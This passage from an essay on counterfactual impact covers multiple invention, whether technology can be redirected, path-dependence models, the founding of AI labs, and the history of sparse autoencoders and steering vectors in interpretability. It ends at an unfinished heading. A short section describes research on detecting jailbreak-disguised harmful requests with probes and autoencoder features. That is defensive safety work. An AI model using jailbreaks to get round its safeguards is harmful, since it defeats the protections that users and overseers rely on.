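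### Multiple invention among famous technologies

Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, estimated the rate of multiple invention among important technologies. He selected about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of inventions that changed history, and searched the record of each for other inventors. He counted earlier descriptions of a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, serious attempts to build the invention, and cases in which more than one inventor succeeded or nearly did. He excluded copies, such as Thomas Hancock's method of vulcanising rubber, which Hancock developed only after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber.

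Potter found at least one of these for 105 of the inventions (55 per cent). For 72 (38 per cent), more than one inventor had succeeded or come close. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain built jet engines independently, and seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of each other. The overall rate changed little between 1800 and 1970 and varied little between electrical, chemical, mechanical and other inventions.

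These shares are much higher than 2 to 3 per cent, as one would expect from a list of famous inventions. But they can't be used directly in Clancy's formula, because Potter counted rivals without measuring how far behind they were. Bell Labs tried to patent the transistor in 1948, but the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had filed a patent for a similar device in 1926. Nobody could have built a working version with the materials available then, so Lilienfeld's patent is poor evidence of how soon someone else would have made a transistor. The Bell Labs team's worry that semiconductor researchers at Purdue University would beat them is better evidence.

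The 85 inventions without a known rival may not be singletons either, because other people give up once someone succeeds, and historians write less about those who gave up. Potter also had to decide many borderline cases himself, and generally trusted historians who described two inventors as independent. Lemley still goes further than Potter's results in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, saying that surveys of hundreds of significant new technologies show that almost all were invented simultaneously or nearly so. He adds that the exceptions often began with an accident or experimental error, which rivals cannot plan to repeat.

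Clancy thinks the most fragile ideas are those that turn out to be important but didn't look it beforehand. Few people work on them, so if one researcher gives up, the next may not come along for decades. Potter's list gives some reason to doubt this. It includes both inventions that people badly wanted at the time, such as a mining lamp that would not set off explosions, and discoveries whose importance became clear only later, such as electrical induction. Multiples were common across the list, but Potter did not separate the two groups and calls this weak evidence.

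An idea can also go from looking unpromising to looking important. RLHF seemed impractical to most of the researchers Christiano talked to before 2017, so few people were likely to try it. Once GPT-3 showed what language models could do, any company that wanted to sell one had a reason to look for something like RLHF. The chance per year that someone else would develop it was probably far higher in 2021 than in 2017, so no single rate can describe how replaceable the work was.

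### Discoveries that nobody else was near

In *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth asked LessWrong readers for discoveries that nobody else was anywhere close to making. He argued that lists of multiples (discoveries made independently by more than one person) help people who want to know which parts of history were bound to happen, but that a researcher who wants a large counterfactual impact should study singletons.

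Wentworth offered four candidates. Claude Shannon's information theory explained how much information any channel can carry, and the closest earlier work Wentworth knew of was 20 years older and lacked the core ideas. Albert Einstein worked out what the mathematics of special relativity meant, and Wentworth recalled that others had already had the mathematics for two decades. Louis Pasteur assembled the evidence that germs cause disease two centuries after the invention of the microscope. Penicillin followed roughly 30 years after someone noted that mould kills bacteria, though Wentworth's source for this was Google's AI model Gemini.

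A long wait before a discovery is evidence that few people were close to it, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. If each of a hundred important discoveries had a 10 per cent chance of being made each year, about 12 would still take more than 20 years by luck alone, and someone looking for singletons would pick those.

One reader objected that a singleton is hard to verify unless the world ignored it for a long time. The quick acceptance of Shannon's and Einstein's ideas suggests that their fields may have been ready for them, and any close competitor would have lost the chance to publish. Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance did go unnoticed for decades, but several scientists then rediscovered them at about the same time. So although Mendel was far ahead of everyone else, he seems to have had little effect on when biologists learned the laws. Merton had made the related point that a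 discovery has to reach other scientists before it can do any good, and that a second or third discoverer makes this more likely.

The same reader listed three kinds of evidence that might be convincing. Everyone in a small field could say they had been nowhere near the result, though they might be modest, or unaware of what their students would have done a year later. Someone could find a lost proof in an antique shop after 40 years, and mathematicians could immediately call it a major advance. Or a donor could put a billion dollars into a subject that had made no progress for decades, and breakthroughs could follow, though the donor might have chosen the subject because it was already close to a breakthrough.

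People also have to agree on what the discovery was. Another reader nominated singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models such as neural networks learn. The discussion then turned to whether the theory was a deep advance or another way of describing something researchers already knew.

Merton's view of genius lies between Wentworth's singletons and the idea that everyone is replaceable. He thought other scientists would eventually have made all of a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would have taken many of them to do it. On that view, even Einstein's impact was a speed-up, though perhaps a long one.

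## Whether the direction of a technology can be changed for good

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, think about technology much as Merton thought about science. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. They argue that banning some technologies and promoting others only delays the stream, as a barrier would. If they are right, nobody can redirect a technology for long, and people who work on AI can affect only the timing of what happens.

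### The case that only the date is open

The argument is that inventions appear soon after they become possible, and that societies with no contact invent the same things. Nobody can hold back a technology forever if it gives its users a large advantage that nothing else provides. AI that fully replaces human workers will give its users such an advantage, so on this view people can choose only how soon it arrives.

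Barnett and colleagues cite cases such as aluminium smelting as evidence that inventions appear as soon as they can. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that companies still use. The essay also cites GPT-4. Judging by Nvidia's revenue, enough computing power to train a model like it first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

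Famous cases of parallel discovery are poor evidence of how often it happens, and counts across whole fields give much lower rates. Parallel discoverers are also less independent than they look. *Measure for Measure* points out that researchers who work separately still draw on the same scientific knowledge. Hall and Héroult had both learned the chemistry of the 1880s, so their success is little evidence of what people with a different science would have invented. The GPT-4 example is also weak because people worried about AI risk helped to found OpenAI, so how quickly it built GPT-4 doesn't show how soon anyone would have trained such a model without them.

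It is also unclear what counts as "possible". Martin (2013), in *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?*, describes a problem that the philosopher Ian Hacking raised about claims that science had to turn out as it did. If such a claim applies only to groups that start with the same questions, instruments and assumptions, it is trivial that they get the same results. A similar problem arises with the telephone. Elisha Gray had the idea and the skill to build one but saw no money in it. If commercial interest is one of the conditions for an invention, the claim that invention follows quickly once the conditions are met tells us little. If it isn't, Gray's case is hard to reconcile with that claim.

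One argument that technological development is inevitable is that isolated societies developed in similar ways. When the Spanish arrived in Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both peoples irrigated their fields, laid out streets in grids, used money and zero, and had bureaucracies to collect taxes. An older essay, *Progression of the Inevitable*, also treats the similar order of inventions on different continents as evidence of inevitability. It adds trends such as the steady improvement of computer chips, which it says do not change when people try to shift them.

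In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, who co-founded a company that builds AI models for individual users, replied to the Mechanize essay point by point. He notes that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts. The Maya built a paved causeway more than sixty miles long without using wheeled vehicles on it. Historians often explain the absence of wheeled transport by the lack of suitable animals, but a wheelbarrow needs no animal, and the Incas had llamas but used them to carry goods rather than pull carts.

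These cases show that a society can leave a useful technology unused for centuries. They are less informative about a connected world, where a company can copy a rival's AI method within months. Drago answers that the claim "in the future all technology will diffuse" is unfalsifiable, and that spreading an invention is different from inventing it. That is true, but a laboratory that hopes to keep AI on an unusual path still has to worry about diffusion, because one competitor on the usual path may be enough to spread that approach.

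### Nuclear power and human cloning

Governments have held back some technologies and failed to hold back others. Barnett and colleagues discuss the two best-known examples, nuclear power and nuclear weapons. They think regulation could nearly end nuclear power in the United States because coal, oil, gas and dams could do the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but people smuggled the designs abroad. American restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years.

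Choosing between substitutes can matter a great deal. A country that burns coal instead of using nuclear power gets the same electricity but much dirtier air. Drago gives renewable energy as an example of deliberate steering. Governments and investors paid for solar power while it was still too expensive to compete, and mass production then made it cheap. Solar power might eventually have become cheap without them, but getting it earlier changed which power stations people built in the meantime, and power stations run for decades.

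Human cloning fits the argument less well, and the Mechanize essay concedes that it "appears to be a genuine counterexample". The essay argues that cloning would take many decades, or even centuries, to give a country a competitive advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. Drago objects that this makes the theory impossible to refute, since any technology people manage to hold back can be said to have lacked a decisive advantage. The objection is fair, but supporters could make the theory testable by stating in advance how large an advantage makes a technology unstoppable and how long a ban would have to last to prove them wrong. They have done neither, though an AI that could do any job would probably exceed whatever threshold they chose.

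Even a ban that lasts only one generation can be valuable if people use the time to prepare.

### Full automation with different outcomes

The Mechanize essay's strongest argument is that tools that assist workers will lose to machines that replace them. Someone has to be in the room to use a vacuum cleaner, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Drago hopes assistive tools can stay competitive for a long time because they have more potential customers, so their makers could learn faster and cut costs, as solar panel makers did. He admits he cannot guarantee this. Once a machine can do the whole job cheaply and well, keeping a person involved usually makes the work more expensive, because that person has to be paid.

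Even if full automation is coming, people may still be able to change more than its date. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Matthew Barnett, one of the essay's three authors, guessed that wages had a two in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 100 years. If that happened, whether people lived well would depend on who owned the machines and whether governments shared out the income, and the order of inventions doesn't determine either.

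Another critic agreed that economic forces shape societies but used the comparison with water to argue against the essay. Water flows downhill, but lakes and glaciers hold some of it far above the sea for a very long time. The critic also thought that Britain's colonies were always going to become independent, but Canada and Australia did so gradually and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

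Clancy uses the same distinction in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* to reach a middle position. People can probably do a lot to change the timing, order and details of technologies, but the major types tend to appear eventually. Barnett and colleagues cite the eyes of vertebrates and of animals such as octopuses, which evolved separately but both have a lens, an iris and a retina. Of the two, only the vertebrate eye has a blind spot, where the optic nerve passes through the retina.

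Hacking asked readers to rate from one to five how much science could have turned out differently. Martin thinks no such scale can work, because contingency is "a 'what' question, not a 'how much' question". Hacking himself thought scientists might have asked different questions, but that the right answers to those questions were more or less fixed. Others think scientists could have used different instruments, or chosen another of several theories that fit the same observations. Someone can therefore believe that a general type of technology, such as electric power, was inevitable, but that details such as the shape of the plug were not. For AI, the general type might be a machine that can do any job, while the details include whether it does what people intend and who controls it, which could matter more than anything else about the machine.

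### How an early choice can last

A detail chosen by accident can persist if each person who adopts it makes it more attractive to the next, an effect economists call increasing returns to adoption. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gives the example of an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. At first they mix. Once enough drivers happen to use one side, driving on the other becomes dangerous, and soon everyone joins the majority. Something as trivial as a dog running into the road could decide which side they settle on. Technologies can work in the same way, because engineers improve the ones that people use.

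In Arthur's model of two competing technologies, an early lead can become permanent. Puffert gives a numerical version in *Path Dependence*, which can be illustrated with petrol and steam cars as the two technologies. Half of all buyers prefer petrol, valuing the first petrol car at 10 and the first steam car at 8. The other half have the opposite preference. A car's value rises by 1 for every ten people who have already bought that type. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and at first they all follow their own taste. But once petrol leads by more than 20 sales, its extra popularity outweighs the steam lovers' preference, so they buy petrol too and steam never recovers.

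With equal numbers of each type of buyer, the lead moves up and down until one side wins by getting 21 ahead, which takes 441 sales on average. After that, an extra buyer changes nothing. If sales are level, one extra petrol buyer raises petrol's chance of winning from 50 to about 52 per cent. The effect is the same whether each side has sold one car or a hundred, because only the size of the lead matters.

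### The Pólya urn

Early choices matter even more in a Pólya urn, a standard model of how the rich get richer. The urn starts with one black ball and one red ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The black balls could represent adopters of one technology and the red balls adopters of another.

The share of black balls eventually settles at a value between 0 and 100 per cent, and every value is equally likely. Three draws show why. The chance of drawing black, black and then red is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and the chance of drawing black, red and then black is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. Two blacks and a red can come in three orders, so their total chance is 1/4. The chance of three blacks is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, and the other two results, one black and no blacks, each have a chance of 1/4 too.

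The final share can be anything, but its expected value equals the share at the start. This follows from a general result in Mailler (2023), in *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn*, which gives the whole distribution of the final share for any starting mixture. We can therefore work out how much one extra adopter is worth:

| Balls before | Add one black ball | Expected final share of black | Chance that black ends with a majority |
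|---|---|---|---|
| 1 black, 1 red | 2 black, 1 red | from 50% to 66.7% | from 50% to 75% |
| 100 black, 100 red | 101 black, 100 red | from 50% to 50.2% | from 50% to 52.8% |

Adding one ball moves the expected final share by almost 17 percentage points at the start, but by only a quarter of a point once the urn holds 100 balls of each colour. From then on, the final share will be between about 43 and 57 per cent in 95 per cent of cases. As *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) puts it, the first handful of steps "basically determine" the long-term behaviour.

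This result depends on how strongly popularity attracts new adopters. In the ordinary urn, a colour with twice as many balls is twice as likely to come up. If it were four times as likely, one colour would eventually come up on every draw. If it were less than twice as likely, as when the chance is proportional to the square root of the number of balls, the two shares would even out in the long run, whatever the early draws were. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) gives the general conditions for both cases.

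The final shares also don't depend on the starting mix if every draw adds some balls of both colours. Mailler finds it surprising that such an urn reaches the same final share whether it starts with one ball of each colour or with a million red balls and one black. The Mechanize argument assumes that technology works like this urn, on the grounds that physics and economic incentives pull every society towards the same mixture. Arthur's island is at the opposite extreme. Most disputes about whether a redirection will last are about which of these processes is at work.

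Path dependence also doesn't mean that people can deliberately direct a technology. If something as arbitrary as a dog can determine which side of the road everyone uses, the outcome could easily have been different, but nobody could have planned it. To redirect a technology, a contributor has to act before the outcome is settled and know by then which choice is better.

### Keyboards, railway gauges and coal wagons

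The most famous historical example is the QWERTY keyboard. In the economist Paul David's account, which Puffert summarises, its designers were partly trying to stop the keys jamming on an early typewriter that soon went out of use. QWERTY then became the standard because typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on it first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which led more students to learn QWERTY. The Dvorak keyboard, introduced in the 1930s and meant to be faster, never caught on.

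Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. The experiments that strongly favoured the Dvorak layout were dubious, and other studies put its advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman later estimated about 10 per cent. Either way, retraining typists would probably cost more than it saved. Puffert, who has defended path dependence in his own research, accepts this but points out that Liebowitz and Margolis did not address the role of typing schools. So QWERTY may well have become the standard by accident, but this did little harm.

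Railway gauges provide clearer evidence that an accidental choice can last. More than half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, because George Stephenson had used that width on a tramway for horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. He used it again on the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for others. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Many engineers today would prefer a wider gauge but don't think converting is worth the cost. Spain's gauge differs from France's, and changing it has been estimated to cost $5 billion.

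In 1995 the critics of the QWERTY story objected more generally that people can often see a bad outcome coming and have a reason to avoid it. In Arthur's model, everyone chooses a technology that is better at first over one that would be far better once many people used it. But in a real market, the owner of the second technology could sell it at a loss until enough people had it, then raise the price and profit. The critics would not call a mistake a market failure if correcting it would cost at least as much as living with it.

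Foresight doesn't always help people avoid lock-in. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) found that lock-in can become more likely when people try to predict what others will choose. This seems to have happened with video recorders, when manufacturers and shops backed VHS over Betamax partly because they saw others doing so and expected it to win.

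Some costly choices have lasted too. British railways still used very small coal wagons in the mid-twentieth century, although one historian calculated that replacing them would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. Collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, regulations protected those owners, and the railways would have saved little until most of the wagons had been replaced. After the Second World War, the government nationalised both the railways and the mines, and modern wagons soon followed.

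These cases suggest that a lasting redirection often has little value. If two options are almost equally good, nobody has much reason to switch, but it also matters little which one people chose. If the rejected option is much better, somebody can usually profit by bringing it back. The coal wagons are an exception because no single owner could gain by acting alone. AI safety could be another, because much of the harm from an unsafe system would fall on people who neither built it nor bought it. The market might therefore never correct a bad choice about safety or preserve a good one.

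### Significance, persistence and contingency

A framework from three philosophers combines these considerations in one formula. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, start with an event and some feature of the world that it affects, such as the use of QWERTY keyboards. Let T be how long the feature lasts if the event happens, and V the total value it contributes in that time. The event changes these by ΔT and ΔV compared with the baseline. Then:

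- Significance is ΔV/ΔT, the average value of the extra time.
- Persistence is T, the feature's total duration.
- Contingency is ΔT/T, the share of that duration that depends on the event.

Multiplying persistence, contingency and significance gives ΔV, the value of the event's effect on the feature. In the paper's example, a feature is worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive periods. It would have existed in the second and third periods anyway, and the event adds the first and fourth. Persistence is 4, contingency is 2/4 and significance is (1 + 8)/2 = 4.5, so ΔV is 4 × 0.5 × 4.5 = 9.

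Contingency distinguishes a redirection from a speed-up. Suppose the engineer's boiler rule stays in force for 30 years. If the regulator would never have adopted it without the memo, the rule's contingency is 1. If the regulator would have switched to the same rule ten years later anyway, the memo accounts for only ten of the 30 years, so the contingency is a third and the memo produced a ten-year speed-up rather than a redirection.

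The formula doesn't work if an event improves a feature without changing how long it lasts, because ΔT is then zero. MacAskill and colleagues therefore offer another version, in which significance is the feature's average value per period, V/T, and contingency is ΔV/V. In the example this gives 15/4 × 4 × 9/15, which is again 9.

When a change's persistence and contingency are uncertain, multiplying their averages can give the wrong answer. Suppose a safety practice is equally likely to be a fad or a necessity. A fad lasts one year and would never have existed without its inventor. A necessity lasts 99 years but would have started on the same day anyway. Average persistence is 50 years and average contingency is one half, so multiplying them credits the inventor with 25 years. The true expected contribution is half a year, because the inventor adds one year if the practice is a fad and nothing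 if it is a necessity. Persistence and contingency are often linked in this way because the forces that preserve a change, such as profit or convenience, are often the same ones that would have produced it without the contributor.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that advanced AI could make deliberate changes last, although some people think nearly all such changes eventually fade, with extinction as the main exception. A dominant government could train an AI system to enforce a constitution, keep copies of the system in many places, and use the original to check that later versions still had the same aims. Rulers might also live indefinitely or design their successors' values. The essay compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot.

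This would remove some of the ordinary causes of change, such as the death of rulers and the arrival of new generations. But the prediction concerns technology that doesn't exist, and it assumes that whoever holds power will want to make its values permanent and can prevent outsiders from interfering. If the prediction is right, redirections made shortly before such a system takes over could be worth far more than past experience suggests.

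### The founding of the AI laboratories

People worried about AI risk helped found DeepMind in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI's founders partly wanted a counterweight to Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Without DeepMind, the other two might not exist in anything like their present form.

The laboratories probably made AI arrive earlier. Drago notes that OpenAI began as a non-profit with a billion dollars pledged by donors who expected no return, and that most people there did not expect ChatGPT to succeed. An ordinary company might have waited until the profits were more obvious. He concludes that such choices, together with Google's decision to publish the transformer design, have brought general intelligence decades closer, because experts' forecasts of the time remaining have shrunk tenfold since 2020. But forecasts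 can also shrink because the earlier ones were wrong. Drago also offers the AI industry as proof that people can steer technology, but an early arrival shows only that they can speed it up.

A simple calculation suggests a delay of years rather than decades. Suppose the cost of training a given model halves every year as chips and methods improve, and that without these laboratories no company would have paid more than a tenth of what OpenAI paid. The cost would have taken about 3.3 years to fall that far, or 6.6 years if it halved only every two years. Both figures could be too low, because the laboratories developed some of the better methods and their success drew money into chips. They could also be too high if Google, which already had the transformer and plenty of money, would have paid more.

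The laboratories may also have changed what kind of AI people built. Some safety researchers who blame them for the race think that the present approach, one very large model that can do almost anything, was not inevitable. They argue that OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 drew the whole field towards it, and that researchers might otherwise have combined smaller, more specialised systems. Once most of the money and talent had moved, they argue, increasing returns would have kept them there. Others think somebody would eventually have noticed that larger models work better. The origin of the transformer supports this second view of the general approach, because the Google researchers who developed it were not trying to make AI safe. It does not settle which company would have led or what its leaders would have cared about.

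Defenders of the laboratories usually rely on that last point. Customers would have paid for some safety work anyway, but they have less reason to pay for research on dangers that would appear only in much more capable systems. The founders' concerns probably made the most difference to that research.

How long this difference lasts depends on which urn the industry resembles. When only two or three groups were trying to build general AI, one cautious group could shift the expected mixture a great deal, as the third ball does. Researchers tend to join companies that share their aims and sometimes leave to start similar ones, as Anthropic's founders did, and this reinforces the early mixture. But every laboratory also needs investors, customers and chips. If those needs push all laboratories towards the same behaviour, the founders' aims will fade even if the founders started early. OpenAI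 gives some reason to expect this, since it started with donors who wanted no return and by 2025 was the most valuable private company in the world.

Some invented numbers can illustrate how to weigh the two effects against each other. Suppose that each year of lost preparation raises the chance of a catastrophe by half a percentage point, and that having cautious founders lowers it by three points, but only if their priorities survive until AI becomes dangerous. If the laboratories brought AI forward by three years, they added 1.5 points of risk, so founding them did more good than harm only if those priorities have more than a 50 per cent chance of surviving. That chance would have to exceed 83 per cent for a speed-up of five years, the figure people gave in one online exchange for the wider community's effect, and about 2 per cent for a speed-up of five weeks.

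## Interpretability: parallel discovery and a shared choice of method

Interpretability is a kind of safety research that the AI laboratories might have neglected under different founders. In 2022 and 2023 several groups developed the same interpretability method, the sparse autoencoder, and left good records of who knew what and when. By 2026 some of the field's pioneers doubted that the field had needed the method.

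### One neuron, several concepts

A neural network consists of layers of neurons, simple units that each produce a number called an activation. The obvious way to study a network is to look at what makes each neuron respond, but neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In Inception v1, an image-recognition network, one neuron responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

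The leading explanation was superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept has its own combination of neurons and each neuron belongs to many combinations. The overlaps cause little interference as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the concepts again. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used this version:

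- Hidden layer: c = ReLU(Mx + b)
- Reconstruction: x̂ = Mᵀc
- Loss: L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The input x is a list of activations from the language model, say 512 numbers. The autoencoder multiplies x by a matrix of weights, M, and adds a bias, b. ReLU then replaces any negative numbers with zero, which gives a longer list, c, of perhaps 1,024 numbers. Each number in c is the strength of one "feature", and each feature's direction is a row of M. The reconstruction, x̂, is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength.

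Training adjusts M and b to make the loss small. The first term of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the strengths multiplied by a constant, α, which pushes most of the strengths to zero. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 1 whenever the text is Korean. The autoencoder can reproduce this with a separate feature for each neuron, which adds 2α to the loss, or with one feature that covers both, which adds about 1.41α. Training therefore favours a single "Korean" feature.

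The penalty also tends to make the autoencoder underestimate how strongly a feature is present. If a feature's true strength is 2 and α is 1, an estimate of g gives a loss of (2 − g)² + g, which is lowest when g is 1.5.

### Who knew of whose work

Researchers had already trained sparse autoencoders on images by 2011, and others had used related methods to split up the lists of numbers that represent words. In March 2021, *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, by Yun and colleagues, extended the idea to transformers. It treated a word's representation inside the network as a sum of a few elementary "transformer factors" and learned one dictionary of factors for all the layers.

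In September 2022 Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which showed superposition arising in tiny networks. It proposed three remedies: build networks without superposition, find the hidden features afterwards by dictionary learning (the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders), or combine the two.

Three months later, Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, released *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. The company had made artificial activations from 512 known features compressed into 256 dimensions, and a simple sparse autoencoder recovered nearly all the features. The results on a real language model were inconclusive, but Lee Sharkey and his two co-authors published anyway so that others could start building on the method.

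The post cites Anthropic's paper as its motivation and thanks Trenton Bricken, later the first author of *Towards Monosemanticity*, for comments. Replying to the post, Tristan Hume of Anthropic wrote that his team had been "working on very similar things", also with autoencoders. So Conjecture and Anthropic reached the method separately, but from the same starting point and with some contact before either published.

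Cunningham's team built on Conjecture's work, replicating and extending the method in a series of posts in the summer of 2023. Sharkey supervised the project, and the team's paper came out in September. Anthropic's paper appeared on 4 October. Bricken and colleagues call Cunningham's project a "parallel investigation", but they had read its interim posts and thanked several of its members for comments. The two papers confirm each other's results. However, both teams had read the 2022 work, so the papers are weak evidence that the method would have appeared without it.

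Bricken and colleagues wrote that Sharkey's team deserved credit for concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still exploring several approaches. But Anthropic's publicity sheet *Unlocking AI understanding* says that the company's team "pioneered" the use of dictionary learning to look inside AI models. Someone who read only the sheet would greatly overestimate Anthropic's counterfactual impact on the method.

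### How much earlier each group made it available

Sharkey later guessed that the Conjecture post had gained this line of research between 0.1 and 4 months. The publication dates give rough figures for the other groups:

| If this had been missing | Who would have supplied the method | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture's post | Anthropic, which was already testing autoencoders | 0.1 to 4 months, by Sharkey's guess |
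| Cunningham's paper | Anthropic's paper | About three weeks |
| Anthropic's October 2023 paper | Cunningham's paper, already out | None |
| All of Anthropic's work on superposition | Somebody building on Yun's paper | Unknown, possibly years |

The last delay is the hardest to estimate. *Towards Monosemanticity* reviews earlier work and mentions no use of dictionary learning on transformers in the 21 months between Yun's paper and Conjecture's post. The technique was available, but few people had a reason to look for more features than there were neurons. Anthropic's largest speed-up probably came from supplying that reason in 2022, rather than from *Towards Monosemanticity*, the paper that became famous.

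The October paper did add scale. Cunningham's team trained its autoencoders on about 10 million data points and Anthropic used 8 billion, though on a much smaller language model with a single layer. Bricken and colleagues found that more data made the features sharper. They also calculated that an autoencoder 100 times as wide as a layer of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion parameters and could cost more to train than the original model, an expense that a team of volunteers could not have met.

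In May 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, by a member of Cunningham's team, judged the autoencoder's design almost identical to the one both teams had used eight months earlier. The money had mostly paid for greater scale, which allowed Anthropic to demonstrate the method on a product people used.

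Anthropic's work also brought attention. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explained the October paper to a wide readership. Cunningham's paper had reported similar findings weeks earlier. For example, it described a feature that responded to apostrophes, and removing that feature made the model less likely to predict the "s" that often follows.

### Steering vectors

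Steering vectors have a similar history but needed much less money. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations as it runs, to shift its behaviour in a chosen direction. In May 2022 Subramani, Suresh and Peters used optimisation to find vectors that made the language model GPT-2 produce chosen sentences. A year later Alex Turner and colleagues published a method that needed less computation. They ran a larger version of GPT-2 on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other and added the difference back in while the model wrote. They had tried the same subtraction on a network that solved mazes, and they acknowledged the 2022 work.

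In June 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues at Harvard shifted a model's activations in directions associated with true statements, which roughly doubled its score on a test of truthfulness. That October Andy Zou and colleagues presented a broader set of such techniques. They cited both Turner's and Li's work, so they were building on earlier research rather than making a parallel discovery.

Without Turner's team, researchers would have had Li's version about a month later, though they might have waited longer for a method that needs only two prompts. Without the 2022 paper, the delay would probably have been small too, because Turner's method did not use that paper's optimisation procedure. Anyone with a modest computer could test the idea, so a large laboratory could have done little to speed it up.

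### How the field gathered around one method

In 2024, interpretability was small enough for a few teams to set its direction. That April, Anthropic (2024) estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions worldwide in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a network, and that its own team filled 17 of them. The same month, Google DeepMind listed its interpretability team's two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and studying them further. In June, OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) described a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4.

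Both companies moved within months of Anthropic's paper, which suggests they were quick to follow it, but the method also had its own advantages. It needed no labelled examples, it could find concepts nobody had thought to look for, and larger laboratories were well equipped to scale it.

As an alternative, Anthropic had also trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This makes superposition impossible, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues explain this with an example of a neuron that can only be on or off and four equally common concepts, each of which predicts a different next word. If the neuron responds to one concept, three next words are equally likely whenever it is off, and the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two concepts, two next words are equally likely whether it is on or off, and the loss is ln 2,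 or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. Anthropic dropped this approach because of the experiments, not because another method was more popular.

### The tests of 2025

The early evidence for sparse autoencoders relied heavily on automated scoring. One language model reads texts that activate a feature and describes the feature. A model then uses the description to predict the feature's activations on other texts, and the score measures how well the predictions match the actual activations. In Cunningham's paper, autoencoder features scored clearly higher than neurons in the early layers but showed minimal improvement over them in the last layer.

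In an appendix to *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic described training an autoencoder on a transformer with random weights, which had learned nothing. The autoencoder's features got a higher median automated score than those from the trained model, though human raters preferred the trained model's features. Fifteen months later, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that quality scores were broadly similar for random and trained networks across model sizes and layers. A good score could therefore reflect patterns in the text instead of anything the model had learned.

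Other researchers asked whether the features were useful. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared classifiers that used autoencoder features with ordinary logistic regression on the model's activations. It covered more than a hundred datasets and several difficult conditions, such as scarce or mislabelled data. On average, logistic regression performed better in every condition. The paper also noted that few negative results had been published before.

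In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test closer to safety work. They wanted to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with "jailbreaks" (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) that were not in the detector's training data. They had expected a detector built from a few meaningful features to work better on new jailbreaks, because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

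The best detector was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations in a layer. It was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector using one autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Citing these results and parallel work, the team decided to give less priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders.

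This tested one use of sparse autoencoders. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) replied that the method's strength is in finding concepts that researchers did not know to look for. A linear probe cannot do that, because someone must first label examples of the concept. But Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, cast doubt on discovery as well. Their autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of the known features in artificial data. Conjecture's had recovered nearly all the features in its own artificial data, so success in such tests depends greatly on how researchers construct the data.

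### The return to neurons

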